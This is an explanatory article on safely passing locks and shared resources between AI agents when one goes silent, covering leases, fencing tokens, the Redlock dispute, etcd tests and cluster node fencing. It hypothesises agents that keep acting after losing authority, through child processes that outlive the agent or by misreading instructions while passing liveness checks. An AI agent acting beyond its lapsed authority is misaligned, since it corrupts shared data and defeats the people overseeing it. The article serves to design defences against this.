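# Handing over shared resources and authority when an AI agent goes silent but may still be acting

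## Why silence does not show that an agent has stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and a harness carries them out. The harness is ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls, holds its credentials, and starts or stops it. Organisations that run several agents often have them share files, task lists, machines, budgets and accounts. Where two agents could do damage by changing the same thing at once, organisations usually give one of them the sole right to change it, and pass that right on when the agent finishes or fails. This arrangement is hardest to maintain when the agent with the right stops answering, because it may still be acting when its replacement takes over.

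Suppose that agents A and B look after a company's production database. A has a lock on it, a recorded right to be the only one using it, and is halfway through changing the layout of the customer table. At 14:02 A stops answering. B has the necessary credentials and is ready to take over the lock. If the lock is a lease, it expires after a set time unless A renews it, so by 14:07, say, the record shows no holder and B may enter its own name. The record then correctly shows that B is entitled to change the table, but A may still be changing it. B's only evidence that A has stopped is that A hasn't replied.

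At least four situations would produce the same missing reply:

| What has happened to A | Can A still change the database? | What follows if B takes over |
|---|---|---|
| It has crashed | No, although a command it sent earlier may still run | B is the only holder |
| Its machine has paused it | Not now, but it will carry on from the same point when it resumes | Two agents act once A resumes |
| It is slow | Yes | Two agents act at once |
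| It has lost its link to B but not to the database | Yes | Two agents act at once |

The lost link is a partition, a break in communication that leaves both sides running but unable to reach each other. A may be working normally and find that B has gone silent.

The wider term is partial failure, which means that some members or links of a system have failed while others keep working. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1997) treats this as a difference in kind between programs spread over several machines and programs on one. On a single computer, a failure either takes everything down or is visible to the operating system, which can inform the parts still running. Separate machines have no shared operating system to do this, and a dead network link looks the same as a dead processor at the other end.

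### What a timeout can establish

The obvious tool for B is a timeout, which means waiting for a set period and then treating A as gone. When the period ends, B knows only that no message from A arrived in that time, by B's own clock. B can only infer that A has stopped. The 1997 essay gives an example of this kind of inference going wrong. A programmer's application keeps crashing on timeouts when it puts work into a queue, so the programmer changes it to retry until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some jobs now run two, three or four times, because the queue had accepted requests that the application treated as failed.

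Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, built a theory on the assumption that it will sometimes be wrong to infer from silence that a process (a running program) has crashed. They give each process a failure detector, which keeps a list of the other processes it suspects have crashed. In the version they sketch, every process regularly sends a message that it is alive, which engineers usually call a heartbeat. If B receives no heartbeat from A within the timeout, B's detector adds A to the list. If a heartbeat arrives later, the detector removes A and lengthens its timeout for A, so that it makes the same mistake less often.

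Chandra and Toueg judge a detector by two properties. Completeness means that it eventually suspects every crashed process permanently, and accuracy limits its false suspicions. A timeout easily achieves completeness because a crashed process sends no heartbeats, but accuracy is hard. They prove that their lengthening timeout eventually stops making mistakes, provided that after some moment the system's delays stay under some limit. The processes know neither the moment nor the limit, so at 14:07 B cannot tell whether its suspicion of A is correct or a mistake made because the timeout is still too short.

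Silence, however long, cannot prove that A has crashed. But if A answers a message that B sent after beginning to suspect a crash, the answer proves that A had not crashed when the suspicion began.

The same difficulty underlies the best-known impossibility result in the field. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) considered processes that have no synchronised clocks, cannot detect when another process has died, and exchange messages that can take arbitrarily long to arrive. They showed that if even one process may stop unannounced, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the processes will ever agree on a single yes or no. The result rules out only a guarantee under these assumptions. Systems that work in practice assume some limit on delays, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes when it applies the result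 to AI agents.

### Two ways to guess wrong

Distributed-systems engineers distinguish safety from liveness. Safety means that something bad never happens, in this case two holders acting on the database at once. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, in this case someone finishing the work on the customer table.

B can be wrong whether it takes over or waits. If it takes over while A is merely slow, it may mistake the half-changed table for damage and restore last night's copy while A is still writing to it. If it waits and A is dead, the table stays half changed and every service that needs it is held up. The harm from waiting grows by the minute, but an engineer can usually end it by stepping in. Two agents holding the table at once may do all their damage within seconds, and there may be no way to undo it. The right amount of caution depends on the resource. Two agents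 that summarise the same document waste a little money, and it would be silly to leave the document untouched for an hour to prevent that.

Shortening the timeout gets work moving again sooner but produces more false suspicions that an agent has stopped, and lengthening it does the reverse.

Chandra and Toueg designed algorithms in which a false suspicion can delay a decision but can never lead two processes to decide differently, so an application may lose liveness but not safety. This works because the algorithms treat suspicion as a "hint", and a falsely suspected process keeps its place and continues to take part. Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, a toolkit for building distributed applications, which removed a suspected process from all its groups. This in effect forced the process to crash, so to the application the Isis detector never appeared to make a mistake. But each premature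 timeout removed a working member, so the designers had to set timeouts near the worst case, and the version that Chandra and Toueg describe waited more than ten seconds.

A handover resembles Isis more than it resembles the hint, because B takes A's right and uses it rather than just noting that A may be gone. But the database example lacks the part that made Isis consistent, since the end of a lease does not force A to do anything. Even if A were expelled from the team's message channel, the database would still accept A's commands because it does not check team membership. The handover therefore needs a further safeguard. The database can check a fencing token, a number that rises with each handover, and reject requests from an earlier holder. Or B can wait for confirmed isolation, which is evidence from outside A that A can no longer affect the database.

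### How an AI agent can be silent and still active

Servers go silent mostly because a machine, program or network has failed. AI agents also go silent for other reasons, many of them routine. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft standard for reporting what agents are doing, that an agent may be healthy while it waits for a human to approve a step or while its model provider temporarily refuses further requests. Some kinds of silence are harmless, but in the following five, the agent or something it started can still change the shared resource.

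- A long tool call. The harness has passed a command to a tool and is waiting for the result, and the model produces nothing until the result comes. Changing a large table can take a long time. Calling the command off may not work either. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of a standard for connecting agents to tools, the side that gives up waiting should cancel its request, but the cancellation may arrive after the work has finished, and a server may ignore it where the request cannot be cancelled. In the Model Context Protocol library for the Ruby language, a tool finds out about a cancellation by checking for it in its own work loop. A tool whose programmer left out the check will simply run on.

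- A wait to retry a model request. The service that runs the model is overloaded or returns an error, and the harness waits before it tries again. Anthropic documents that its coding agent, Claude Code, retries such failures up to ten times, with growing pauses, before it shows an error. An agent in this state is doing nothing for the moment. When a retry succeeds it picks up the plan it had before, which may include the next change to the customer table, and by then B may have held the lock for some minutes.

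- A lost final reply. A finishes the job and reports it, and the report never arrives. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe the same trouble between an agent and its tools. They separate the response channel, through which the agent gets its acknowledgement, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world, and warn against taking "no response" for "no effect". Their example is a payment that succeeds while the confirmation goes missing; a retry pays again. If B redoes A's work on the strength of A's silence, B makes this mistake on A's behalf.

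- A child process that outlives the agent. Agents often work by starting other programs: a script, a test run, a data migration in the background. On common operating systems the end of one program does not by itself end the programs it has started. The harness can be gone, with no heartbeat and no entry in the list of running agents, while the migration script continues under A's credentials.

- A request already queued elsewhere. A has handed its command to a job queue, a payment provider or a deployment service, which will act on it in its own time. Protocols differ on what should happen if the sender then disappears. Microsoft's *Other Local Events*, a passage in one of its protocol specifications, tells a server whose client disconnects midway to complete the requested action anyway, even though it can no longer return all the results. The Model Context Protocol has the opposite rule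 for connections over the web, where a server must treat the disconnection as a cancellation. B would have to know which rule governs each service that A had been using.

With the child process and the queued request, A may really be dead. A perfect failure detector would report the crash correctly and B would take over, but the table would still change while B was working on it. B therefore needs to know whether anything A started can still reach the database, as well as whether A is running. An action that has been sent but whose outcome is not yet known is called an in-flight effect, and A's death does not cancel it.

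Better status reports help with part of this. Under ASP, each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, and a server marks the agent as unreachable if heartbeats don't arrive. While they do arrive, the agent can also report that it is awaiting approval or has hit a rate limit, and the server can detect that it is alive but making no progress. This would spare B many false suspicions. But "unreachable" describes only the connection, so once the heartbeats stop, the server, like B, cannot determine what the agent is doing. ASP is at version 0.1, and its designers present it as a proposal for discussion.

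### Agents that fail without stopping

All of this assumes that A, if it fails, fails by stopping. Most methods in distributed computing assume the same. Chandra and Toueg study crash failures, in which a process works correctly until it halts and never recovers. Fischer and colleagues likewise set aside Byzantine failures, in which a faulty process may do anything, including sending messages according to some malevolent plan. Papers often assume the even more convenient fail-stop model, in which a process halts and the others can reliably find out that it has. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, state that nobody can implement that model in a system with no limits on delay. Methods for Byzantine failures exist, but they need more members and more messages, and fewer systems use them.

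AI agents fit the assumption badly. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that the older theory is a good foundation for understanding teams of agents, but concedes that it often presumes well-defined failures, whereas a language model's failures can lie in the meaning of its output. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) makes a sharper distinction, saying that a machine is typically alive or dead while an agent's reasoning gets gradually worse, and that checking whether an agent is doing its task correctly is far harder than checking whether a machine is alive. This oversimplifies machines, because engineers have long had trouble with gray failures, in which a server stays available while its work deteriorates. *MeshHeal* (2026) builds on research into gray failures and applies the idea to agents by having reviewers score their output, because a degraded agent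 may otherwise keep taking part in every task.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) focuses on agents that give fluent wrong answers without signalling doubt. It treats crashes and timeouts as directly observable failures that ordinary timeouts and retries already handle. That is reasonable when a caller only wants an answer, since a second agent can supply it, but it does not hold for a handover in which B wants A's lock. B observes only that A has not replied, and retrying the work with another agent may produce two holders.

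An agent that keeps responding but does the wrong thing is also a worry for shared resources. Suppose A replies to every message and renews its lease on time, but has misread its instructions and is deleting the wrong customers. A handover that waits for silence will never begin. Someone has to notice the error and take away A's authority while it still passes every liveness check, which is the problem of stopping an AI agent.

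A can also behave wrongly while it is silent, so the choice of protection matters. Some lease schemes rely on A to check the time before each change and to stop once its lease has expired. This fails if the lease expires while A is paused between the check and the change, or if A ignores the result. If the database itself refuses A's changes, the protection does not depend on A's good behaviour, as long as the database can refuse changes made by every route available to A.

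## A paused lock holder and the Redlock dispute

The usual protection against a holder that never comes back is a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for workstations that keep copies of files from a shared server. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program with a ten-second lease. During those ten seconds it can reuse its copy without checking with the server, because the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval. If somebody installs a new version and the workstation doesn't respond, the server makes the change once the lease expires. An unresponsive workstation therefore delays the change by at most ten seconds, and the server doesn't need to determine whether it has crashed.

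A longer lease needs fewer renewals but means a longer wait after a crash. Gray and Cheriton estimated from measurements of a system called V that, for a file used by one workstation, a ten-second lease would cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of the amount generated by checking at every use. Longer leases would save little more. Short leases also make every holder depend on reaching the issuer in time to renew, and many leases lapsing together contributed to the AWS outage of October 2025.

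In this design the server that grants the lease also stores the file, so every change passes through the machine that records who holds a lease. But a lock service often grants locks on things that other machines store, such as the customer database that agents A and B look after, and the database may have no record of the lock.

### When the holder must stop

The issuer and the holder time the lease on different clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that clock errors are dangerous in only one direction. If the issuer's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the issuer may give the resource away while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors make the holder stop early, which adds some traffic. At a minimum, the method needs a known limit on how far the clocks drift.

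Suppose that every clock may run fast or slow by at most a fraction r, and that the issuer waits for a time T on its own clock before it lets anyone else in. In the worst case the issuer's clock is fast, and T is over after only T/(1 + r) of true time. If the holder's clock is slow, it has by then advanced by only (1 − r) times that amount. The holder must therefore stop when its own clock has advanced by

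T(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With T at 30 seconds and r at 1%, this gives 29.4 seconds.

The holder has to start counting before it sends its request. The issuer can't start its own count until the request arrives, so the holder's count ends first. If the holder started counting when it received the grant, and the grant had taken two seconds to arrive, the holder could still be working two seconds after the issuer had let somebody else in. Gray and Cheriton deal with this by subtracting the message delay and an allowance for clock error from the lease, which requires the holder to know how long the message took.

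"Stop" has to mean that the holder's last write has taken effect by the deadline. A can check its clock, see that it has time left, and send a write, but its machine may pause and the network may delay the message before the write takes effect. If A leaves a margin by sending nothing in the last five seconds, for example, it is safe as long as the pause and the delay together take less than five seconds. If nothing limits them, no margin is large enough. A larger T doesn't help, because A can still pause just after it last checks the clock. An hour-long lease lets A work for longer, but it also keeps B waiting for up to an hour if A is dead.

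### Tokens 33 and 34

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives garbage collection as its main example of such a pause. Some language runtimes stop the whole program while they reclaim unused memory, which is normally quick but has sometimes lasted several minutes. A program can also pause while it waits for a disk or for its turn on a busy processor, or because somebody accidentally sent it a stop signal. Networks can cause delays too, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late. An AI agent whose harness is waiting to retry a model request is much like a paused program.

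His remedy is the fencing token. With two programs, A and B, that take turns to update a file, it works like this:

1. A acquires the lease, and the lock service gives it the number 33.
2. A pauses, and the lease expires during the pause.
3. B acquires the lease and gets 34. It sends its write with that number, and the storage server carries out the write and remembers 34.
4. A resumes, has not noticed that its lease is over, and sends its own write with 33.
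5. The storage server has already seen 34, so it rejects the write.

The last step doesn't use a clock, so the outcome would be the same if A had paused for a week, or if A had sent its write on time and the network had delivered it late.

Kleppmann adds that this is a real problem that HBase used to have. HBase is a database that spreads its tables over many servers. Each server records changes in a log, so that a master can recover them and reassign the tables if the server dies. Developers at Apache HBase described in a bug report how a change could be lost. A server has closed its old log and is about to open a new one when a garbage-collection pause stops it. The master assumes the server is dead, lists its log files and begins the recovery. Then the server resumes, opens the new log and records a change in it. That log isn't on the master's list, so the change is lost.

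In the proposed repair, the master first renames the old server's log directory. The file system does not allow a file to be created in a directory that doesn't exist, so when the old server wakes up, it cannot open its new log and restarts. As in the token example, the storage shuts out the old server even if that server still acts as if it is in charge, but this repair uses no number. The contributor nspiegelberg (2011) committed code for the bug in *Revision 1196773*.

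### What the token needs from the resource

The numbers must always increase. If the lock service loses its counter in a crash and starts again at 1, the database will refuse everything from the new holder and keep accepting 33 from the old one. The database must also retain the highest number through its own restarts, or it will accept 33 again.

The database must check the number and perform the write in the same transaction. Otherwise, it may compare A's 33 with the highest number so far, accept it, and then process B's write with 34 before A's. It would then apply A's write based on an outdated check.

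There must also be no way around the check. If A has a second login that needs no token, or has started a migration script that connects directly to the database, the number gives no protection there. This may be the hardest condition to meet for AI agents, because an agent with a command line can often reach the same data in several ways.

Even when all of this holds, checking only writes can lose an update. Suppose a customer has a balance of 100. A needs to add a payment of 10, B needs to deduct a purchase of 20, and the last program to write to the account had the number 32.

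| Step | What happens | Highest number seen | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, holding 33, reads 100 and sends "set the balance to 110". The network delays the message. | 32 | 100 |
| 2 | A's lease expires. B gets 34 and reads 100. | 32 | 100 |
| 3 | A's write arrives with 33. The database has seen nothing higher and accepts it. | 33 | 110 |
| 4 | B deducts 20 from the 100 that it read and writes 80 with 34. The database accepts it. | 34 | 80 |

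The balance should be 90. Both writes passed the check, and if A is still running, it has received a reply that the payment went through. The database had no basis for rejecting A at step 3 because it had received no information about B.

B can fix this by registering 34 at the database before it reads anything. If A's write arrives before the registration, B reads 110 and correctly writes 90. If A's write arrives afterwards, the database refuses it, and B reads 100 and writes 80. The payment is then still outstanding, but A receives a refusal instead of a false confirmation. In either order, the database keeps every write it accepted.

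Hazelcast's *Interface FencedLock* documents a lock with built-in tokens and includes a diagram in which each new holder sends its token to the outside service before its first write. In the trace above, the token would also have to arrive before the first read. Sending the token with that read also works, provided the database records the token before it answers. Kleppmann's example shows tokens only on writes, but he ends by advising readers to enforce them on every access under the lock.

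### Redlock

Kleppmann wrote all this in the course of criticising a particular algorithm. Redis is a fast data store that works mainly in memory, and programmers often use it for locks. With one Redis server, a crash can lose the lock. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and publishes as antirez, designed Redlock to avoid this by spreading the lock over several independent servers, usually five. A client that wants the lock does the following:

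1. It notes the time.
2. It asks each server to store a random value under the lock's name, on condition that the name is free. Each server deletes the entry by itself after a set time.
3. It notes the time again.
4. If a majority of the servers agreed and enough of the set time is left, it has the lock. Otherwise it gives up the attempt.

In antirez's *The Redlock Algorithm*, a lock usually lasts 10 to 30 seconds, and the client waits 5 to 50 milliseconds for each server so that one failed server doesn't use up that time. The random value is at least 20 bytes long, which makes it unique to that attempt. The client deducts 1 to 2% from the remaining time for clock drift. By the formula above, clocks that are each wrong by 1% use up just under 2% of the lease, so a 2% deduction covers them.

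The Redlock specification, which Valkey also publishes, limits the promise of exclusive use to a set period after the client acquires the lock. Redlock is therefore a lease issued by a majority of servers.

Kleppmann objects that Redlock produces no fencing tokens. Its random values are unique, but comparing two of them doesn't show which is later. A counter on one Redis server could be lost if that server failed, and counters on several servers would get out of sync. He thinks Redlock would probably need a consensus algorithm, such as Raft or Paxos, just to generate the tokens. Such an algorithm lets a group of servers agree on a single order of events.

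He also objects that Redlock can grant the lock twice if a clock goes wrong. Suppose A gets the lock on servers 1, 2 and 3 but cannot reach the other two. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, and the server deletes A's entry too early. B can now get the lock on servers 3, 4 and 5, so both clients have a majority. This could happen in practice in 2016 because Redis timed its entries by a system clock that an administrator or a time service could move. Redlock depends on the clocks for safety, whereas bad timing in a consensus algorithm may halt the work but cannot produce a wrong decision.

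His recommendation depends on what the lock is for. A lock for efficiency keeps people from doing the same work twice, and if it fails they pay a few cents more or send an email twice. He recommends a single Redis server for this. A lock for correctness prevents corrupted files or lost data, and for that he recommends a consensus system with fencing tokens. He finds Redlock too elaborate for efficiency and not safe enough for correctness.

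### The case for Redlock

The next day, antirez (2016) replied, starting with what Redlock assumes about time. The servers only need to count seconds at roughly the same rate, not agree on what time it is. He gives an error of 10% as an example, so one machine's five seconds may really be 4.5 and another's 5.5. Ordinary computer clocks are far more accurate than that. By the formula above, even a 10% error on each side leaves a holder 24.5 seconds of a 30-second lease, though the client would have to deduct 18% instead of the recommended 1 to 2%.

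He argues that clock jumps can be avoided if administrators don't set the clock by hand and the time service corrects it gradually. He adds that an administrator can also break a consensus system by writing bad data into its log. He concedes that Redis should use a monotonic clock, which doesn't jump when the system clock is adjusted, and says he will make the change.

Kleppmann had also described a failure without any clock error. A asks all five servers for the lock and pauses while their replies are on the way. The entries expire, B gets the lock, and A resumes, reads the old replies and carries on as the holder. Antirez rightly answers that Redlock requires A to read the clock again after the replies, so A would find that the lock had expired. A pause that begins just after this second reading does cause the failure. Antirez accepts that, but points out that every lock that expires by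 itself has the same weakness.

He argues that Redlock's random value can protect a resource through compare-and-set, an operation that changes a value only if it is still what the client expects. The client marks the resource with its random value, reads, and then writes only if the mark is still there. He adds that if a store can reliably reject every number lower than the highest so far, it can also issue rising numbers as tokens to Redlock's clients. In his view, a store that can resolve competing writes by itself may need only a weak lock that usually prevents duplicate work.

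His last and most practical point is that people often want a lock because the resource has no other protection. The holder may be calling an outside company's service or moving a physical object, and neither the service nor the object can compare tokens. If two holders act at once, the harm cannot be undone.

The random mark would prevent the lost payment in the table, because it makes the client register before it reads. But random marks have no order, which can cause a failure during a handover. Suppose A gets the lock and pauses before marking the database. Its lease expires, and B gets the lock, marks the database and starts work. Then A resumes and replaces B's mark with its own. The database now rejects writes from B, the current lock holder, and accepts them from A. No single update is lost, but if B's job takes several writes, B is blocked partway through and A works on what B left.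 With rising numbers, the database would have rejected A's 33. The same failure can happen if the store issues the numbers separately from the lock, since A may resume and get a higher number than B's.

antirez doubts that the order is of much use, because after a pause clients may reach the resource in a different order from the one in which they got the lock. That is fair where the clients are equals, each with a small independent update to make. When B is replacing A, however, the resource has to favour the later of the two.

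Kleppmann and antirez agree that a holder can act after its lease has expired. They disagree about whether a lock's safety may depend on clock error staying within a limit. They also disagree about the check at the resource, which Kleppmann thinks is what makes a lock safe, while antirez sees it as a sign that the lock was hardly needed.

Kleppmann's advice seems better where the resource can compare numbers. A clock error then wastes time but doesn't lose data, and the lock is still useful because it saves B an hour of work that the database would reject. His remedy isn't available where the resource can't compare numbers, but that doesn't make Redlock, or any other lock that expires, safer there. Kleppmann added a note to his article saying that the reply made some good points but that he stood by his conclusions.

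### A test of etcd's locks

Jepsen is a project that tests distributed databases by making their machines and networks fail. Kleppmann doubted that Redlock would survive a Jepsen test, and antirez said he would welcome one. Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (2020) covers etcd rather than Redlock, but it is relevant to the dispute. etcd is a small data store that Kubernetes and others use for settings and choosing leaders. It runs on Raft, so it is the kind of system Kleppmann recommends for locks, and it attaches locks to leases.

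Jepsen tested etcd on five-machine clusters. In the most practical lock test, several processes shared a set of whole numbers held in memory, outside etcd. Each process took the lock, read the set, waited about a second and wrote the set back with one number added. If the lock let only one process do this at a time, every number would stay in the set. With two-second leases, five processes and a pause every five seconds, about 18% of the updates recorded as successful were missing.

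The etcd locks also failed without any pauses. In healthy clusters with leases of one to three seconds, two processes generally held the same lock within a few minutes. This was partly because of a bug: etcd didn't recheck a client's lease before granting the lock, so a client that lost its lease while waiting in line could still receive it. The etcd team, which says it had asked for the test, fixed the bug. Longer leases also help, but according to Jepsen neither change can eliminate the problem.

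The 18% figure comes from a harsh set-up, in which the job took one second and the lease lasted two. Losses should be far rarer with a one-minute lease. Another version of the test gave a more useful result. The processes used the same locks but stored the set in etcd itself, and each write was a transaction that etcd carried out only if the lock's entry still existed. This check by the resource kept the updates from interfering with each other.

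So antirez was right that the weakness isn't peculiar to Redlock, and a consensus algorithm behind the lock doesn't cure it. But etcd does supply the fencing token that Redlock lacks. It numbers its changes in a single rising sequence, and a client can use the number of its lock entry as the token. Jepsen recommends sending the token with every operation on the resource, which should reject any token lower than one it has already seen. In etcd's small published demonstration, the user cancels one client's lease by hand and lets a second client write, and the storage program then rejects the first client's late write.

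Jepsen adds that a token keeps the old holder out but doesn't finish or undo what that holder had begun. This limitation matters for any handover. If A loses the lock halfway through a job of several writes, B finds a half-changed table.

### Resources that cannot check a token

Google faced the problem of unprotected resources ten years before the dispute. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a service that Google built in particular to help its systems choose a leader, which may then keep that role for hours or days. Chubby's locks are advisory, meaning they stop other clients from taking the same lock but do not stop anyone from accessing the resource. Google chose advisory locks partly because the resources often belong to other services, which it would have had to rebuild to enforce the locks.

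Chubby provides sequencers for services that can check them. A lock holder can request a sequencer at any time, and it contains the lock's name, whether the lock is held exclusively or shared, and a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The holder sends the sequencer with its requests, and the receiving service should reject any request whose sequencer is no longer valid. Burrows says an existing file server needs only one extra parameter and one if-statement, which is much less work than making it take part in a consensus algorithm. This partly answers the claim that a store able to check tokens needs no lock, because the file server only has to compare two numbers, while Chubby does the harder job of determining who should be in charge.

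The service can check a sequencer in two ways. It can compare the sequencer with the latest one it has received, which leaves the gap in the table above open until B contacts the service. Or it can consult its own up-to-date copy of Chubby's records, which lets it refuse A before it has heard from B.

Each Chubby client also keeps its own estimate of when its lease ends, and deliberately sets it early to allow for the reply's travel time and for a server clock that runs faster than its own. When the estimated lease runs out, the client's library warns the application, blocks its calls to Chubby and tries to restore contact for another 45 seconds by default. The library doesn't block calls to other services, so an application that is also writing to a file server has to stop those writes itself when it gets the warning, which it can't do while paused.

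For services that cannot check sequencers, Chubby offers a lock-delay. If a holder releases its lock normally, another client can take it immediately. If the holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby withholds the lock from all clients for a period the holder chose in advance, up to one minute. This gives messages the old holder already sent time to arrive before another client takes the lock. The limit prevents a faulty client from blocking a resource for long.

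Burrows calls the lock-delay imperfect but recommends it as protection against everyday delays and restarts. Its great advantage is that the resource needs no changes, though it is still another timeout on top of the lease. The 90-second packet delay on GitHub's network or a garbage-collection pause of several minutes could have outlasted even the longest lock-delay that Chubby allowed.

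## Switching off the old server: cluster fencing and two GitHub outages

If a resource cannot block its old holder and no fixed wait is certain to be long enough, the successor can have the old holder disabled before taking over. High-availability clusters do this. They are groups of servers, or nodes, that can take over each other's services when one breaks down. Suppose a node named alice runs a database from a shared disk, with bob as its standby, and alice stops answering. If bob starts the database while alice is still running it, the cluster has a split brain, meaning that two nodes both act as the sole holder, and each may overwrite the other's data.

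Node fencing, also called STONITH ("Shoot The Other Node In The Head"), cuts a machine off from power, storage or network so that it can no longer act on a shared resource. Red Hat's *Fencing*, a chapter of the manual for the cluster manager Pacemaker, requires fencing to work even when the node ignores all commands.

### From suspicion to confirmation

Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Server Fault Isolation with Pacemaker Node Fencing* gives the order of events for a large shared file system. Applied to alice, it runs as follows:

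1. The other nodes detect a fault, for example because alice's regular messages have stopped.
2. The healthy nodes check that they form a quorum, usually a majority of the cluster, and drop alice from the list of members.
3. One of them orders a fence device, such as a remotely controlled power switch, to cut alice off.
4. The fence device reports that it has done so.
5. Pacemaker starts alice's services on bob.

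In the fourth step, the device's report confirms the isolation to bob. A lease has no such step, so bob would have to infer the isolation from the time.

Fencing also prevents a paused program from resuming and finishing an old write. Alteeve's *The 2-Node Myth* describes a file server that freezes partway through a write. Its partner opens the shared file system only after confirmation that the frozen server has been fenced. Fencing reboots the frozen server, so it never "thaws", and the half-finished write is lost with the contents of its memory. After the reboot, the server doesn't offer files again until it has rejoined the cluster.

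Pacemaker also fences alice if it answers normally but a service on it won't stop, because starting that service on bob wouldn't be safe.

### When the order fails

While fencing is in progress, the cluster performs no other operation. Red Hat says in its guide to configuring clusters that normal work resumes only when the fencing has completed or the node has rebooted and rejoined. By default, Pacemaker allows 60 seconds for a fencing order. It can retry a failed order within that time, but not if the first attempt takes the full 60 seconds.

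An administrator can give Pacemaker several fence devices to try in turn. If they all fail, Pacemaker tries them again, but after ten failures by default it no longer retries right away. Until fencing succeeds or alice rejoins, alice's services stay down, even if alice has really crashed and bob could have run them safely.

A person can break the deadlock by checking that alice is off and entering a command to confirm it. Pacemaker then releases alice's services. It can't verify that alice is off, and Red Hat warns that data corruption follows if the machine is still running the cluster's services. If an impatient administrator enters the command without checking, the services are released only because alice has been silent for a while, as they would be with a timeout.

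### Power

The most common way to fence a node is to cut its power. The fence device may be a power switch controlled over the network or a management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that can turn the server off. The device confirms the fencing by reporting that the power is off.

The program that Pacemaker uses for one common type of controller comes with a warning that it might report success before the node is off. The safer setting turns the node off and on with separate commands. The alternative is a single "cycle" command, which Red Hat doesn't support with most fence devices because it may corrupt data.

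A controller that shares alice's power supply fails along with alice. Bob sends the order and gets no reply, which could mean either a power cut or a broken network link. If the power is out, alice is certainly harmless, but bob can't take over without confirmation. The Pacemaker manual therefore requires at least one fence device that does not share the node's power.

A second power supply causes the opposite error. The switch cuts one supply and reports success, but the server keeps running on the other, so bob takes over based on a false report. Red Hat's *Support Policies for RHEL High Availability Clusters* rules out any power device that doesn't fully control whether the server has power. With two supplies, the cluster must turn both off before it turns either back on.

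The order also has to reach the device, and if it travels over the same network as the nodes' regular messages, the fault that silenced alice may block it too. Logging in to alice and running a shutdown command is no substitute, because that depends on alice working properly.

### Storage

Another way to fence alice is to leave it running but take away its access to the disk. This works on disks that support SCSI-3 persistent reservations, part of a standard for storage devices. According to Ubuntu's *fence_scsi*, each node registers its own key with the disk, and one node places a reservation that lets only registered nodes write. Another node fences alice by removing alice's key. An administrator later has to reboot alice by hand.

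The confirmation here comes from the resource itself, the disk. As with a fencing token, it rejects alice's write however long alice has paused, but it checks only whether the sender's key is still registered instead of comparing numbers.

This method protects only the disk. The storage section of Red Hat's *Support Policies for RHEL High Availability Clusters* accepts it only where losing the disk stops the node from doing anything that conflicts with its replacement. It gives the example of a cluster whose only service is a network address. Alice could lose access to every disk and still answer at that address, alongside bob. The fencing must also cover every shared disk, because alice can keep writing to any disk left out.

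Some companies copy their data between storage systems at different sites, which must then copy the list of keys too. If the systems lose contact, one may have removed alice's key while the other still accepts it. Red Hat leaves it to the storage vendor to ensure that the two copies can't diverge, so the split-brain problem must now be solved in the storage systems instead of the cluster.

### A watchdog

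A watchdog is a timer that resets a computer unless a program keeps restarting it. Clusters use it through a program called SBD, which runs on every node. SUSE's *Storage protection and SBD* first describes a version in which the nodes share a small area of disk with a message slot for each node. When the node bob writes a message to alice's slot, SBD on alice reads it and resets the machine. If SBD on alice crashes or hangs, nothing restarts the timer, so the watchdog resets alice.

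Bob receives no report that this has happened, so it treats the message as delivered after a fixed wait, which should be at least twice the watchdog's timeout. In SUSE's example, the watchdog fires after 15 seconds, bob waits 30, and the whole fencing operation may take 40. SBD can also work without a shared disk. In that case, alice resets itself when it loses contact with the majority, and the other nodes wait long enough for the reset to have happened.

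This is weaker evidence than a power switch provides, because bob again depends on a clock. It is still better than an ordinary lease, because a pause that stops SBD from restarting the timer causes a reset instead of a late write. The method also works when no order can reach alice.

Watchdog fencing fails if the watchdog doesn't reset the machine. SUSE recommends a hardware watchdog because a software one needs at least one working processor to run the code that triggers the reset. ClusterLabs' *Using SBD With Pacemaker* warns administrators not to set the waiting time until SBD is running on every node, because bob may otherwise wait for a reset that nothing on alice will carry out. Without a waiting time, a cluster that relies on the watchdog alone won't restart alice's services elsewhere until alice rejoins or an administrator confirms that it is down.

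Cutting the power or resetting the machine also stops every program alice had started. Neither cancels a request alice has already sent to another machine. This limitation matters more for an AI agent that does much of its work through outside services.

### Two nodes that shoot each other

If the link between alice and bob breaks while both are healthy, each stops receiving messages from the other. Neither has a majority, because each holds only one of the two votes. LINBIT's *Startup Behavior of a Two-node Pacemaker Cluster* explains that each then has to fence the other before doing anything else. The logs in SUSE's *Preventing a Fence Race in Split Brain (COROSYNC,PACEMAKER)* show two nodes each recording the other as lost at 15:17:40 and scheduling it to be fenced at 15:17:41.

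Both orders can succeed, which leaves neither node running. Even if one order arrives first and one node survives, it may be the wrong one. In *2 node cluster questions*, a thread on the Pacemaker mailing list, a user describing a test cluster warned that a node with its network cables unplugged could fence the healthy node that was still serving clients. This can happen when the fencing messages go through shared storage, which both nodes can still reach.

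The simplest remedy is to delay one of the orders. In SUSE's example, the order to fence alice waits 20 seconds and the order to fence bob goes out at once. When the link breaks, alice has bob switched off while bob is still waiting, so alice survives. The delay must be set on the device that fences alice, because setting it on the other device would protect bob instead. If alice really has crashed, bob takes 20 seconds longer to replace it.

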